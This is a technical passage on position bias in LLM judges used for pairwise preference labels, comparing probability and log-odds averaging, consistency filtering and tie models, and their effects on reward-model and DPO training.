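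Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders and then taking the most probable verdict can be much more accurate than taking the most probable verdict in each order and combining the two. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these methods using Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, with ties allowed and scored as half a point. Averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known preferences, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench.

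The two methods give the same answer when the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders, so the whole gain must come from pairs on which the verdicts differed. For those pairs, the probabilities show which preference was stronger, while the verdicts alone do not. This is the most direct evidence that averaging recovers useful information from inconsistent pairs, though it comes from one small, older judge, and Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the resulting labels.

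Picking a winner from the averaged probabilities also has a drawback. On RewardBench, it raised the mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because the method now named a winner on uncertain pairs and was sometimes wrong. Keeping the average as a soft label gave about the same accuracy, 73.2%, with a lower error of 0.21 to 0.22, so soft labels are the better choice when the probabilities are available.

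### Why averaged labels fit no single set of rewards

If averaging multiplied every reward gap by the same number, the labels would still fit the Bradley–Terry model, with smaller rewards. It does not. Take three responses A, B and C with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and a judge with b = 2:

| Pair | Gap | Preferred response first | Preferred response second | Average | Log-odds of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
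| A over B | 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

The first two log-odds add up to 0.90, not 1.05, so no set of three rewards can reproduce these labels. The judge's underlying preferences fit the model perfectly and the order term is the same on every pair, so the averaging alone breaks additivity.

Cai and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Their proof treats the log-odds of the average as a function of the gap, g(Δ). Simplifying the expression for p_avg gives

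g(Δ) = Δ − log[(1 + C e^Δ) / (C + e^Δ)], where C = (e^b + e^(−b)) / 2.

The slope of g at zero is 4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)), which is less than 1 whenever b is not zero. The slope approaches 1 for very wide gaps, so g must curve.

If the reward gaps in a triangle of comparisons are x between A and B and y between B and C, the labels fit one set of rewards only if g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y). A smooth function that satisfies this for all x and y must be a straight line through zero, and g is not. The equation can still hold for particular values, such as when two of the three responses have exactly the same reward. But Cai and colleagues show that these values form a set of measure zero, so rewards drawn from any continuous distribution would satisfy the equation with probability zero.

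The error also always goes in the same direction when all three rewards differ: the log-odds between the best and the worst response exceed the sum of the log-odds for the two steps between them. This happens because g gets steeper as the gap widens. In the example, the first unit of gap adds 0.45 and the second adds 0.60.

The theorem applies only where three responses form a triangle, each compared with the other two. If a dataset has only two responses per prompt and no other comparison connects them, any soft label fits, because each pair can have its own reward gap. Li and colleagues' dataset has nine responses per prompt, and thus 36 possible pairs, but they avoid the problem by keeping only the winner of each pair. Averaging preserves the winner of each pair, so under the order-term model exact averages create no cycles, and many sets of rewards produce the right winners.

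### How large the error is

For a small order term, Cai and colleagues derive the approximation

g(Δ) ≈ Δ − (b²/2) tanh(Δ/2),

where tanh(Δ/2) is the quantity u from above. Since u is always below 1 in absolute value, the correction stays below b²/2. With b = 0.3, close to the values fitted to Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 on short factual answers, the log-odds are off by less than 0.045. Errors of this size disappear in the noise of most datasets.

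The square makes the error grow quickly. The table uses the exact formula and the same three responses as before. The sign of b makes no difference, because the average includes both orders.

| Order term b | A over B | B over C | Sum | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

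At b = 1, roughly GPT-5.1's order term on the factual answers, the labels deviate from additivity by about 4%. At b = 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5's order term on news summaries, the labels retain almost no preference to fit. The small-b approximation already fails at b = 2, where it gives 0.08 instead of 0.45 for a gap of 1.

Even at b = 2, the gaps' failure to add up matters less than their shrinkage. Cross-entropy training on the three averaged labels would give gaps of about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.99. These correspond to probabilities of 0.62, 0.62 and 0.73, each within about one percentage point of its label (0.61, 0.61 and 0.74). The true gaps are 1, 1 and 2, so the reward model would get the ranking right and keep the gaps nearly in proportion, but at about half their true size. Cai and colleagues likewise caution that a good fit is still possible even though their theorem rules out an exact one.

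### Averaging log-odds instead

Under the order-term model, both problems disappear with log-odds averaging, because the order terms cancel:

½[(Δ + b) + (Δ − b)] = Δ.

When the true gap Δ is 1 and the order term b is 2, the judge's probabilities in the two orders are 0.95 and 0.27, which are log-odds of 3 and −1. The mean of the log-odds is 1, which equals Δ and gives a soft label of 0.73. Half their difference is 2, which equals b. Averaging the log-odds for each of the three pairs in the example gives gaps of 1, 1 and 2, and the first two add up to the third, as they should.

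The method requires only that, within a pair, being first helps i exactly as much as it helps j, so b can vary between pairs. If b is 2 on one pair and −1 on another, it cancels on both. This is an advantage over swap-averaging, which would shrink the two preferences by different amounts. The advantage matters for judges such as GPT-4, whose order effect seems to change direction from pair to pair.

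However, the judge's probabilities have to be available. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get a soft label from a judge: read the token probabilities, ask for a number, or repeat the query and count the verdicts. Token probabilities are the cheapest, but some services don't return them and others return them only for the most likely tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) mentions a commercial interface that returns only the top 20. If the losing verdict isn't among them, its log-odds are unknown.

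### Probabilities near 0 and 1

Log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in a probability close to 0 or 1. If the judge's probability for i in one order changes from 0.999 to 0.9999, the swap-average rises by less than 0.0005, but the average log-odds rise by 1.15, which turns a difference with no practical meaning into a substantial reward gap.

Judges that reason in writing before the verdict routinely produce probabilities close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion already and the verdict token repeats it. Wang and colleagues measured how spread out GPT-4o's verdict probabilities were when it ranked pairs from RewardBench. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it.

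*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a fact-checking task with four possible verdicts. Over 279 answers in which a judge reasoned before answering, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. If a pairwise judge behaved like this and picked the first slot in both orders, it might give i a probability of 0.99998 when i is first and j a probability of 0.999999 when j is first. The log-odds for i would be 10.8 and −13.8, and their mean of −1.5 would produce a label with an 82% preference for j, based on digits in the fifth and sixth decimal places. Swap-averaging would give i a probability of 0.49999, which correctly shows that the verdicts split.

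These probabilities also depend on the particular reasoning the judge generated in that call, so a developer who wants to measure the judge's overall confidence has to repeat the whole call several times and count the verdicts.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, used counts to compare answers from AI tutors. Their judge, gpt-6-luna with reasoning turned off, played a student and chose between two answers. They covered both orders and both ways of assigning the letters A and B, and sampled four choices from each of the four resulting prompts. If n of the four choices were A, the log-odds for that prompt were

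log[(n + ½) / (4 − n + ½)].

The added halves keep the result finite when all four choices agree. The final label came from the mean of the four log-odds, with their signs aligned so that positive values always favoured the same answer.

This prevents extreme values by capping the log-odds. Four identical choices give log-odds of log 9, about 2.2, so no label can go above 0.9. Between 73% and 79% of prompts hit the cap. The cap breaks additivity for wide gaps, so true gaps of 2, 2 and 4 can become at best 2, 2 and 2.2. More samples per prompt would raise the cap only slowly, since even 40 identical choices give log-odds of 4.4.

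The judge favoured the first answer by 0.24 to 0.48 in log-odds, depending on the set of simulated students. The results from the two orders correlated at only 0.65 to 0.72 across comparisons. Puech and colleagues conclude that averaging removes the constant bias towards the first answer but not the disagreement specific to each comparison. The ceiling weakens this evidence somewhat. When most results sit at either end of the scale, even a constant bias can move a close pair from one end to the other, which lowers the correlation.

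An order effect specific to one comparison biases the average when it isn't the same size for both responses. Suppose that coming first adds 1 to the log-odds of i but only 0.2 to those of j, perhaps because i has a strong opening and j a strong ending. The judge's log-odds for i are then Δ + 1 when i comes first and Δ − 0.2 when j does, and their mean is Δ + 0.4. A judge with a gap of Δ + 0.4 and a symmetric order effect of 0.6 would give the same two numbers, so repeating the calls on this pair can't reveal the error. Comparisons with a third response can reveal an error if the log-odds don't add up across the three pairs, but they can't identify which pair is biased.

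## Discarding inconsistent pairs or recording them as ties

Swap-averaging gives every pair a label, even when the judge picks the same position in both orders and so reveals little about the responses. Consistency filtering drops such pairs from the training data, while tie labelling keeps them and records that neither response won. Both methods need only the judge's verdicts, so they work when its probabilities are unavailable.

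### The filter and the pipelines that use it

For each prompt with two responses i and j, the software

1. queries the judge with i first and translates its answer into i, j or a tie;
2. queries it again with j first and translates the answer in the same way;
3. stores i as the winner if both answers name i, or j if both name j;
4. discards the pair in every other case.

The filter outputs hard labels, ready for a reward model or DPO. If it keeps a share r of the pairs, each label requires an average of 2/r calls, or 2.5 calls at a retention rate of 80% and 20 calls at 10%.

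Published retention rates cover roughly that range. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* kept 80% of its pairs. Xue, Liu and Hu (2026) used a much stricter filter in *ZooWork-ShopRanker* to train rerankers, models that sort product search results. Two judges from different model families, Qwen3.5-122B and Gemma-4-31B, each compared two products for a shopper's query in both orders, with ties allowed. A pair entered the training data only if all four verdicts named the same product.

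The team also judged 23,000 pairs for a benchmark, choosing products that an existing search engine had ranked next to each other. Gemma named the same product in both orders on 43.0% of these pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 30.8% and Qwen on only 8.5%. All three judges consistently named the same product on 1,843 pairs. The training rule would therefore have kept between 8.0% and 8.5% of this set. The benchmark uses a looser rule, which keeps a pair if at least one judge names the same product in both orders and no judge does so for the other product. This rule keeps 45.7% of the pairs. Only 139 pairs were discarded because judges consistently chose different products. On the other 12,350 discarded pairs, no judge chose consistently, but the published counts don't separate explicit ties from reversals.

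The share of pairs kept also depends on which pairs the developer submits. Xue and colleagues tried to improve their reranker by sending the judges pairs that it scored as nearly equal. The share that yielded an agreed label fell from 26% to 6%, because many of these pairs were two good products or two bad ones, which the judges called ties.

A related filter also checks the verdict against a known answer. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge answers about images, using pairs where they knew the better answer, often because they had inserted errors into the other one. They kept the judge's written reasoning only if the judge chose the better answer in both orders. The two-order check selects the training examples but doesn't determine their labels, which come from how the pairs were made.

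Evaluations that produce no training data also often query a judge in both orders. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, counted contradictory verdicts as draws when they measured GPT-4's preference for longer answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) counts them as errors, since one response in each of its pairs is objectively correct, and treats a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which chooses among several candidate solutions to a problem, picks the winner at random when the verdicts contradict each other. These rules change a judge's score or the answer a user receives, so they are not evidence about models trained on filtered labels.

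### What a surviving label measures

The order-term model gives a simple answer if the two calls are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities in the other. The following derivation uses that model, not measurements of real judges.

The judge names i with probability σ(Δ + b) when i comes first and σ(Δ − b) when i comes second. The probabilities of the two outcomes that survive the filter are

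- both verdicts name i: σ(Δ + b) σ(Δ − b)
- both verdicts name j: σ(−Δ − b) σ(−Δ + b)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, the first probability divided by the second is

e^(Δ + b) × e^(Δ − b) = e^(2Δ).

Among the pairs that are kept, the order term cancels and the log-odds are 2Δ, because the two verdicts are independent and their log-odds add.

With Δ = 1 and b = 2, the judge picks i in both orders on 25.6% of attempts and j in both orders on 3.5%, a ratio of e², or about 7.4. The better response is preferred in 88% of the surviving labels, compared with 73% for a single call without an order effect and 61% for a single call in random order.

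As with log-odds averaging, the order effect cancels only if coming first helps both responses in a pair equally, though b can differ between pairs. If coming first adds 1 to the log-odds of i but only 0.2 to those of j, the surviving labels have log-odds of 2Δ + 0.8 instead of 2Δ.

A single reward, equal to twice the judge's latent reward, could have produced the labels that remain after filtering. If three responses have latent rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reward gaps after filtering are 2, 2 and 4, and the first two add up to the third. The gaps implied by swap-averaged labels do not add up in this way.

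Stricter filters increase the scale of the rewards further. If a pair is kept only when two independent judges with the same latent reward choose the same response in both orders, the log-odds become 4Δ. Xue and colleagues used a rule of this form for training, although their judges probably don't share one reward or make independent errors.

### Doubled rewards and the strength of training

Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged, but it changes how far training moves the policy. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is usually β times a measure called the KL divergence, and the best policy then satisfies

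π(i)/π(j) = π_ref(i)/π_ref(j) × e^((r_i − r_j)/β),

where π(i) is the probability that the policy gives response i and π_ref(i) is the reference model's probability. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

The temperature β plays the same role in DPO. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the corresponding formula for the ideal DPO policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability ratio between i and j by the odds of the preference label raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model finds i and j equally likely, the reward gap is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then labels with log-odds of 0.5 make i about 148 times as likely as j under the ideal policy. Filtered labels, with log-odds of 1, make i about 22,000 times as likely, and doubling β to 0.2 brings the ratio back to about 148.

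A developer who tunes β on the filtered data will compensate for the doubling without noticing it. The doubling matters more when a developer reuses a β from unfiltered data, or mixes filtered labels with single human verdicts, which makes the same reward gap appear at two different sizes in one dataset. Comparing filtered and unfiltered labels at the same β also confounds the effect of the filter with that of a weaker penalty.

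The formula describes the best fit to plentiful data. With only one hard label per pair, the size of the learned gaps also depends on how long the model trains and how well it generalizes across prompts.

### How many pairs survive

The retention rate is the sum of the two surviving outcomes:

σ(Δ + b) σ(Δ − b) + σ(−Δ − b) σ(−Δ + b).

This simplifies to

cosh Δ / (cosh Δ + cosh b), where cosh x = (e^x + e^(−x))/2.

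| Order term b | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 61% | 79% | 96% |
| 1 | 39% | 50% | 71% | 95% |
| 2 | 21% | 29% | 50% | 88% |

The sign of b does not affect the rate, which is exactly one half when the gap and the order term have the same magnitude. In the top row, the judge has no order effect, but the filter still discards many pairs because of chance reversals.

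With b = 2, about a fifth of pairs with equally good responses also pass the filter, and their labels are no better than chance. Passing the filter therefore doesn't prove that one response is better.

Pairs with a larger gap are more likely to be kept, so a filter that keeps fewer pairs can look more accurate simply because the pairs it keeps are easier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of agreement among several AI judges, controls for this by comparing filters at the same retention rate, so that they differ only in which items they keep.

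### Judges that repeat their answers

The doubling depends on the judge sampling its verdicts at random. If the software always takes the most probable verdict, the filter keeps a pair only when its gap is larger in absolute value than the order term b. With b = 2, it never keeps a pair with a gap of 1 and always keeps one with a gap of 4.

Every remaining label then has the correct direction but contains no information about magnitude. Pairs with gaps of 2.1 and 6 get the same label, however often the developer repeats the calls. A reward model trained on these labels can learn which response wins, but the sizes of its gaps will come from its architecture and training settings.

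Sampling temperature links the two cases. It divides the log-odds before the judge samples a verdict, so at temperature T the surviving labels have log-odds of 2Δ/T. This is 2Δ at a temperature of 1 and 4Δ at 0.5, and it grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero.

Repeated calls indicate which case is closer to reality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini flips 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1. If this is the rate at which two identical calls disagree, the judge's answers are mostly repeatable. The rate could arise because the judge gives its preferred verdict about 96% of the time on every pair, or because it chooses at random on 16% of pairs and always repeats its verdict on the rest.

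Other judges are less certain. The same paper simulates random verdicts from a judge's token probabilities, and on 43% of pairs the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Two identical calls on those pairs would disagree at least 32% of the time.

For judges that answer without extended reasoning, swapping the order of the answers usually changes the verdict more often than repeating the same call. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), two judges read each pair of answers three times in each order. Repeated calls in the same order were inconsistent in about 4% of cases, while swapping the order changed the majority verdict in 17%. Zarei and colleagues found the same pattern for GPT-4o-mini, but their two reasoning judges changed verdicts between identical calls more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

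A fixed correction factor of two is therefore hard to justify. It understates how decisive the remaining labels are when the judge's answers barely vary, and it has no basis when the judge makes the same mistake in both orders.

### Errors that both orders share

A judge might prefer a confident but wrong answer whether it appears first or second. The second call then repeats the mistake, and the filter keeps the pair.

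We can add such errors to the model by giving each pair a fixed error ε, which shifts the judge's log-odds towards i by the same amount in both orders. We also assume that the judge always gives the more probable verdict. It then names i twice only if Δ + ε is greater than |b|. If ε varies across pairs with the logistic distribution that underlies the Bradley–Terry model, the judge names i twice with probability σ(Δ − |b|) and j twice with probability σ(−Δ − |b|).

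Across many pairs with the same reward gap, the surviving labels then have log-odds between Δ and 2Δ. At Δ = 1, the log-odds are 1.14 for b = 0.3, 1.43 for b = 1 and 1.74 for b = 2. Agreement between the two orders is more informative when the order effect is strong, because a response then needs a large advantage to win from its worse slot. With a weak order effect, the second call mostly reproduces the first, so agreement adds almost no information to a single verdict.

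Changes in verdicts can also depend on each other. Zarei and colleagues tested this by comparing DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts under two prompts that differed only in whether they offered a tie, an option this judge almost never used. With the article first, 11% of its verdicts changed. If the changes had been independent, the reversal rate would have moved from 53.2% to 52.0%, but it rose to 69.8% because most of the changes went towards the first slot. With the summaries first, independent changes would have raised the rate from 32.7% to 40.7%, but it fell to 30.8%. The experiment shows that small changes to a prompt can shift many verdicts in the same direction, but it doesn't test two calls with identical wording.

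### Ties as a third outcome

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so training on tied pairs requires either a label of one half or a model with three outcomes. Statisticians proposed two such models well before anyone used language models as judges.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold α:

- i wins with probability σ(Δ − α)
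- j wins with probability σ(−Δ − α)
- the pair ties with the remaining probability

When α = 0, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With α = |b|, the formula also describes the judge with shared errors, so for that judge an order effect looks exactly like an inability to perceive small differences.

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie proportional to

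e^(Δ/2), e^(−Δ/2) and 2ν.

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Among pairs that don't tie, the odds are still e^Δ. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that this extension satisfies Luce's axiom, which here requires the odds between two responses to be the same whether or not a tie is possible. Discarding a judge's ties doesn't change the reward gaps if the ties follow Davidson's model, but it exaggerates the gaps if they follow Rao and Kupper's.

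Davidson's model also fits the case of two independent calls. Under the order-term model, the probabilities of naming i twice, naming j twice and giving an inconsistent result are proportional to

e^Δ, e^(−Δ) and 2 cosh b.

This is Davidson's model with a gap of 2Δ and ν = cosh b. A developer who records inconsistent pairs as ties and fits ν along with the rewards would therefore recover the doubled rewards exactly if b has the same size on every pair. The value of ν is 1 without an order effect, 1.5 at b = 1 and 3.8 at b = 2. If b varies, a single ν is too high for some pairs and too low for others.

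If a judge has a tie option, a single call can return a tie and can also be influenced by the order of the responses. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) cites a 1988 proposal for the equivalent problem in sport, where matches can end in draws and the home team has an advantage.

### Training on ties

To train with three outcomes, we replace the usual loss with the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded outcome. For Rao and Kupper's model, with d as the gap predicted by the reward model, the losses are

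- i won: −log σ(d − α)
- tie: −log[1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)]

The tie loss is smallest when the reward difference d is 0, so training on a tie pulls the two rewards together, while training on a win pushes them apart. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video with a tie-aware Bradley–Terry loss and sets its tie parameter to 5. In Rao and Kupper's model, where the parameter is e^α, this value would make equally good responses tie two thirds of the time.

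Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO. In their translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They also trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, and used an earlier DPO model to find the pair of summaries with the smallest reward gap for each post.

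Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the trained models worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. When the same pairs were added with the tie-aware losses, the models performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model. They also predicted smaller gaps between tied responses. On held-out tied translations, the standard deviation of the predicted gap was 13.2 after ordinary DPO on clear pairs, 1.3 with the Rao–Kupper loss and 2.0 with the Davidson loss, all at β = 0.1.

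These results show that hard labels on tied pairs are harmful, but not that training on ties requires a special model. In the ordinary DPO runs, each tied pair had a hard label naming the response with the slightly better score, so training pushed apart responses that were almost equal. The Davidson runs used ν = 1, which gives probabilities of σ(d/2)² for i, σ(−d/2)² for j and 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2) for a tie. Apart from a constant, the loss is then twice the ordinary cross-entropy at a gap of d/2, with a label of ½ for ties. This is ordinary DPO with half credit for ties and half the β, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a tie model from that of half credit.

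The choice of ν matters more when the ties come from a judge with an order effect. Suppose Δ = 1 and b = 2, and the developer records inconsistent pairs as ties but leaves ν at 1. The best-fitting gap is then 0.90, but the correct value for this model is 2. The estimate is too low because, with ν fixed at 1, a large number of ties implies that the responses are similar, but most of these ties come from the order effect. Fitting ν as well gives a value of 3.8 and removes the error.

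Keeping ties may also make little difference. *RENEW* (2026) compares discarding ties with labelling them 0.5, in a different kind of preference learning. Its models learn to predict what happens in mazes, sliding puzzles and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and a tie means two predictions have exactly the same error. Neither option was consistently better. In Sokoban, including ties reduced the baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. Most of the differences were within the margin of error.

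### Why a reversal is a poor sign of a tie

The ties in these experiments came from close or identical scores. A reversal when the order is swapped is weaker evidence that two responses are equally good, because it can also come from a judge that follows position and would reverse on almost any pair.

In the order-term model, how well inconsistency identifies close pairs depends on the judge. With an order term of b = 0.3 and independent calls, 51% of equally good pairs are inconsistent, compared with 22% of pairs with a gap of 2. With an order term of magnitude 4.7, as Claude Haiku 4.5 had on news summaries, the figures are 98% and 94%. Inconsistency is then almost no evidence of the gap's size, and recording inconsistent pairs as ties trains the reward model to give clearly unequal responses the same score.

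An explicit tie in both orders is better evidence of equal quality than a reversal, because the judge twice named no winner. In the experiments by Zarei and colleagues, pairs that three judges called ties in both orders had an average embedding similarity of 0.893, against 0.865 for pairs on which the judge named a winner both times, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. The difference between reversed and consistent pairs was only 0.11 standard deviations. The comparison is only suggestive, because similar texts can still differ in quality and the same summaries appear many times in these averages. Still, it supports storing explicit ties separately from reversals, which takes no extra work.

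### Offering the judge a tie

If judges choose by position when they can't tell two responses apart, a tie option should give them a better alternative. Zarei and colleagues tested this in eight settings, combining their four judges with two prompt layouts. They measured total disagreement, the share of pairs with either a reversal or a tie in only one order, and winner coverage, the share with the same winner in both orders. Winner coverage is also the share of pairs that consistency filtering would keep.

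The tie option alone reduced reversals in seven of the eight settings but increased total disagreement in six, because judges called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, while 26.4% of pairs became ties in only one order.

The researchers then had the judges compare the summaries separately on informativeness, factual consistency, coherence and fluency. In some runs, the judge first wrote a separate analysis of each summary, without naming a winner. This step, which the researchers call reflection, can't depend on the order of the pair, and the judge used the same two analyses in both orders.

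| Judge and layout | Overall verdict, no tie option: disagreement | Overall verdict, tie option: disagreement | Overall verdict, tie option: coverage | Criteria, reflection and tie option: disagreement | Criteria, reflection and tie option: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 37.7% | 57.1% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 45.9% | 42.8% | 57.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
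| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 39.2% | 48.2% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 48.6% | 57.2% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2% | 38.6% | 53.3% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 23.7% | 31.4% | 65.8% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 69.8% | 30.2% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 32.7% | 30.8% | 69.2% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

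Adding both reflection and the tie option to criteria-based judging cut total disagreement by 44% to 65%. However, criteria-based judging alone often produced more disagreement than a simple overall verdict. With the summaries first, for example, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4% of pairs, but its overall verdicts without a tie option had disagreed on only 45.9%. Compared with those overall verdicts, the full procedure reduced disagreement in seven settings and increased it in one, GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

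The full procedure leaves few pairs with a winner. Coverage was 9% to 29%, and judges called ties in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons. With reflection but no tie option, coverage was 37% to 73%. A developer who wanted preference labels from the full procedure would have to discard most of the comparisons or train on the ties, and without human judgments of these summaries, it is unclear how many of the ties are correct.

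Most of the consistent winners came from informativeness, where coverage ranged from 12% to 69%. Coverage for fluency was at most 11%, which is plausible for summaries that are all well written. Informativeness also had the most disagreement, with a median of 43%, compared with 4% for fluency. Order therefore still has the most influence on the criterion that provides the most preferences to learn from.

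Allowing ties didn't make every judge's remaining verdicts reliable. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders under the full procedure, it picked different winners 42% to 51% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random. For DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b, the rate was 7% to 21%.

How often a judge calls a tie also depends on its settings. Zarei and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120b on the same pairs at three levels of reasoning effort, and the share of tie verdicts fell from 12.7% at low effort to 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high. A tie parameter fitted at one setting can therefore be wrong at another, even for the same judge and the same responses.

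## Gathering more evidence and estimating the order effect

Averaging, filtering and tie labelling handle one pair at a time, usually with one answer per order. A developer can also ask the judge about the same pair many times, or use its answers on many pairs to estimate the order term b and subtract it. Estimation can work with very few swapped pairs, but it relies on b being roughly the same across pairs.

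### Three methods from 2023

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score pairs of answers to 80 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. They used a prompt that was common at the time, with instructions to give the two scores first and then an explanation. They also instructed the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment, but the order still had an effect. The conflict rate in the table is the share of questions on which swapping the answers changed the outcome.

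| Judge | Vicuna-13B against | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 favoured the first answer and ChatGPT the second. Wang and colleagues proposed three remedies, each of which builds on the one before.

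Multiple Evidence Calibration changes the prompt so that the judge explains first and scores afterwards. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the scores can't influence them. The method samples k explanations, each with its own scores, and averages the scores.

Balanced Position Calibration adds k samples with the answers swapped. If response r gets the score S_i in sample i when it comes first and S′_i when it comes second, its final score is

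CS_r = (1/2k) × Σ (S_i + S′_i),

and the response with the higher final score wins.

The last method sends the most doubtful pairs to people. Each of the 2k samples gives a win, a tie or a loss for the same response. If p_win, p_tie and p_loss are the shares of these outcomes, the balanced position diversity entropy is

−(p_win log p_win + p_tie log p_tie + p_loss log p_loss).

With six samples, the entropy is 0 when all six agree, 0.45 when they split five to one, 0.69 when they split three to three, and 1.10 when each of the three outcomes occurs twice. People judge the pairs with the highest entropy.

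To measure accuracy, three of the researchers labelled the 80 comparisons between Vicuna and ChatGPT, and their majority verdict served as the standard. The costs below are for all 80 comparisons.

| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 cost | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | 52.7% | $2.00 | 44.4% | $0.10 |
| Explanation first, one sample | 56.5% | $2.00 | 52.6% | $0.10 |
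| Explanation first, three samples | 58.7% | $3.19 | 53.2% | $0.17 |
| Explanation first, six samples | 60.9% | $6.38 | 55.6% | $0.34 |
| Three samples in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 | 58.7% | $0.34 |
| The same, with people judging 20% of pairs | 73.8% | $23.10 | 71.3% | $18.30 |

Having ChatGPT explain before scoring cost nothing extra and gave it its largest gain from any automatic step. It probably also weakened the order effect. ChatGPT's conflict rate was 82.5% when it gave scores first with sampling randomness off, so those conflicts were not sampling noise. The rate fell to 35.0% with the explanation first and three samples.

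The fairest test of swapping compares six samples in one order with three in each order, so that the total number of samples is the same. Swapping added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT. On 80 questions, those gains amount to between one and three questions, which is weak evidence that swapping helps.

Human review added much more, but part of that gain comes from how accuracy was measured. The annotators' majority verdict replaced the judge's on 16 pairs, and accuracy was scored against that same majority, so those pairs became correct by definition. The size of the gain still shows how well entropy identified the judge's mistakes. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, which means that review corrected nine of its 16 flagged pairs, while 16 random pairs would have contained about six mistakes. For ChatGPT, review corrected ten, against an expected six or seven. Selecting pairs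 by entropy therefore finds more errors than selecting them at random, though many of the flagged verdicts were already right.

### Why more samples in one order leave b untouched

Suppose i comes first in all k calls. Under the order-term model, the share of calls in which the judge picks i has mean p = σ(Δ + b) and variance p(1 − p)/k. More calls reduce the noise, but the log-odds of that share converge to Δ + b instead of Δ. Likewise, if the first slot adds c points to a score, averaging more scores doesn't remove them.

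Taking more samples in the same order can make the result worse. In the earlier example with Δ = 0.5 and b = 1, the judge names the better response on 38% of calls when that response comes second. A majority vote over three calls names it 32% of the time, and a vote over nine calls only 22% of the time, because a larger vote is more likely to match what the judge favours in that order. When the better response comes first, a vote over nine calls is right 99% of the time. If software picks the order at random and keeps it for all nine calls, accuracy averages 60%, the same as for a single call.

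In the same example, a majority vote over ten calls picks the better response 75% of the time when the calls are split evenly between the two orders and a coin toss breaks ties, compared with 60% when all ten use one randomly chosen order. As the number of calls grows, accuracy approaches 100% for the balanced vote and 50% for the one-order vote.

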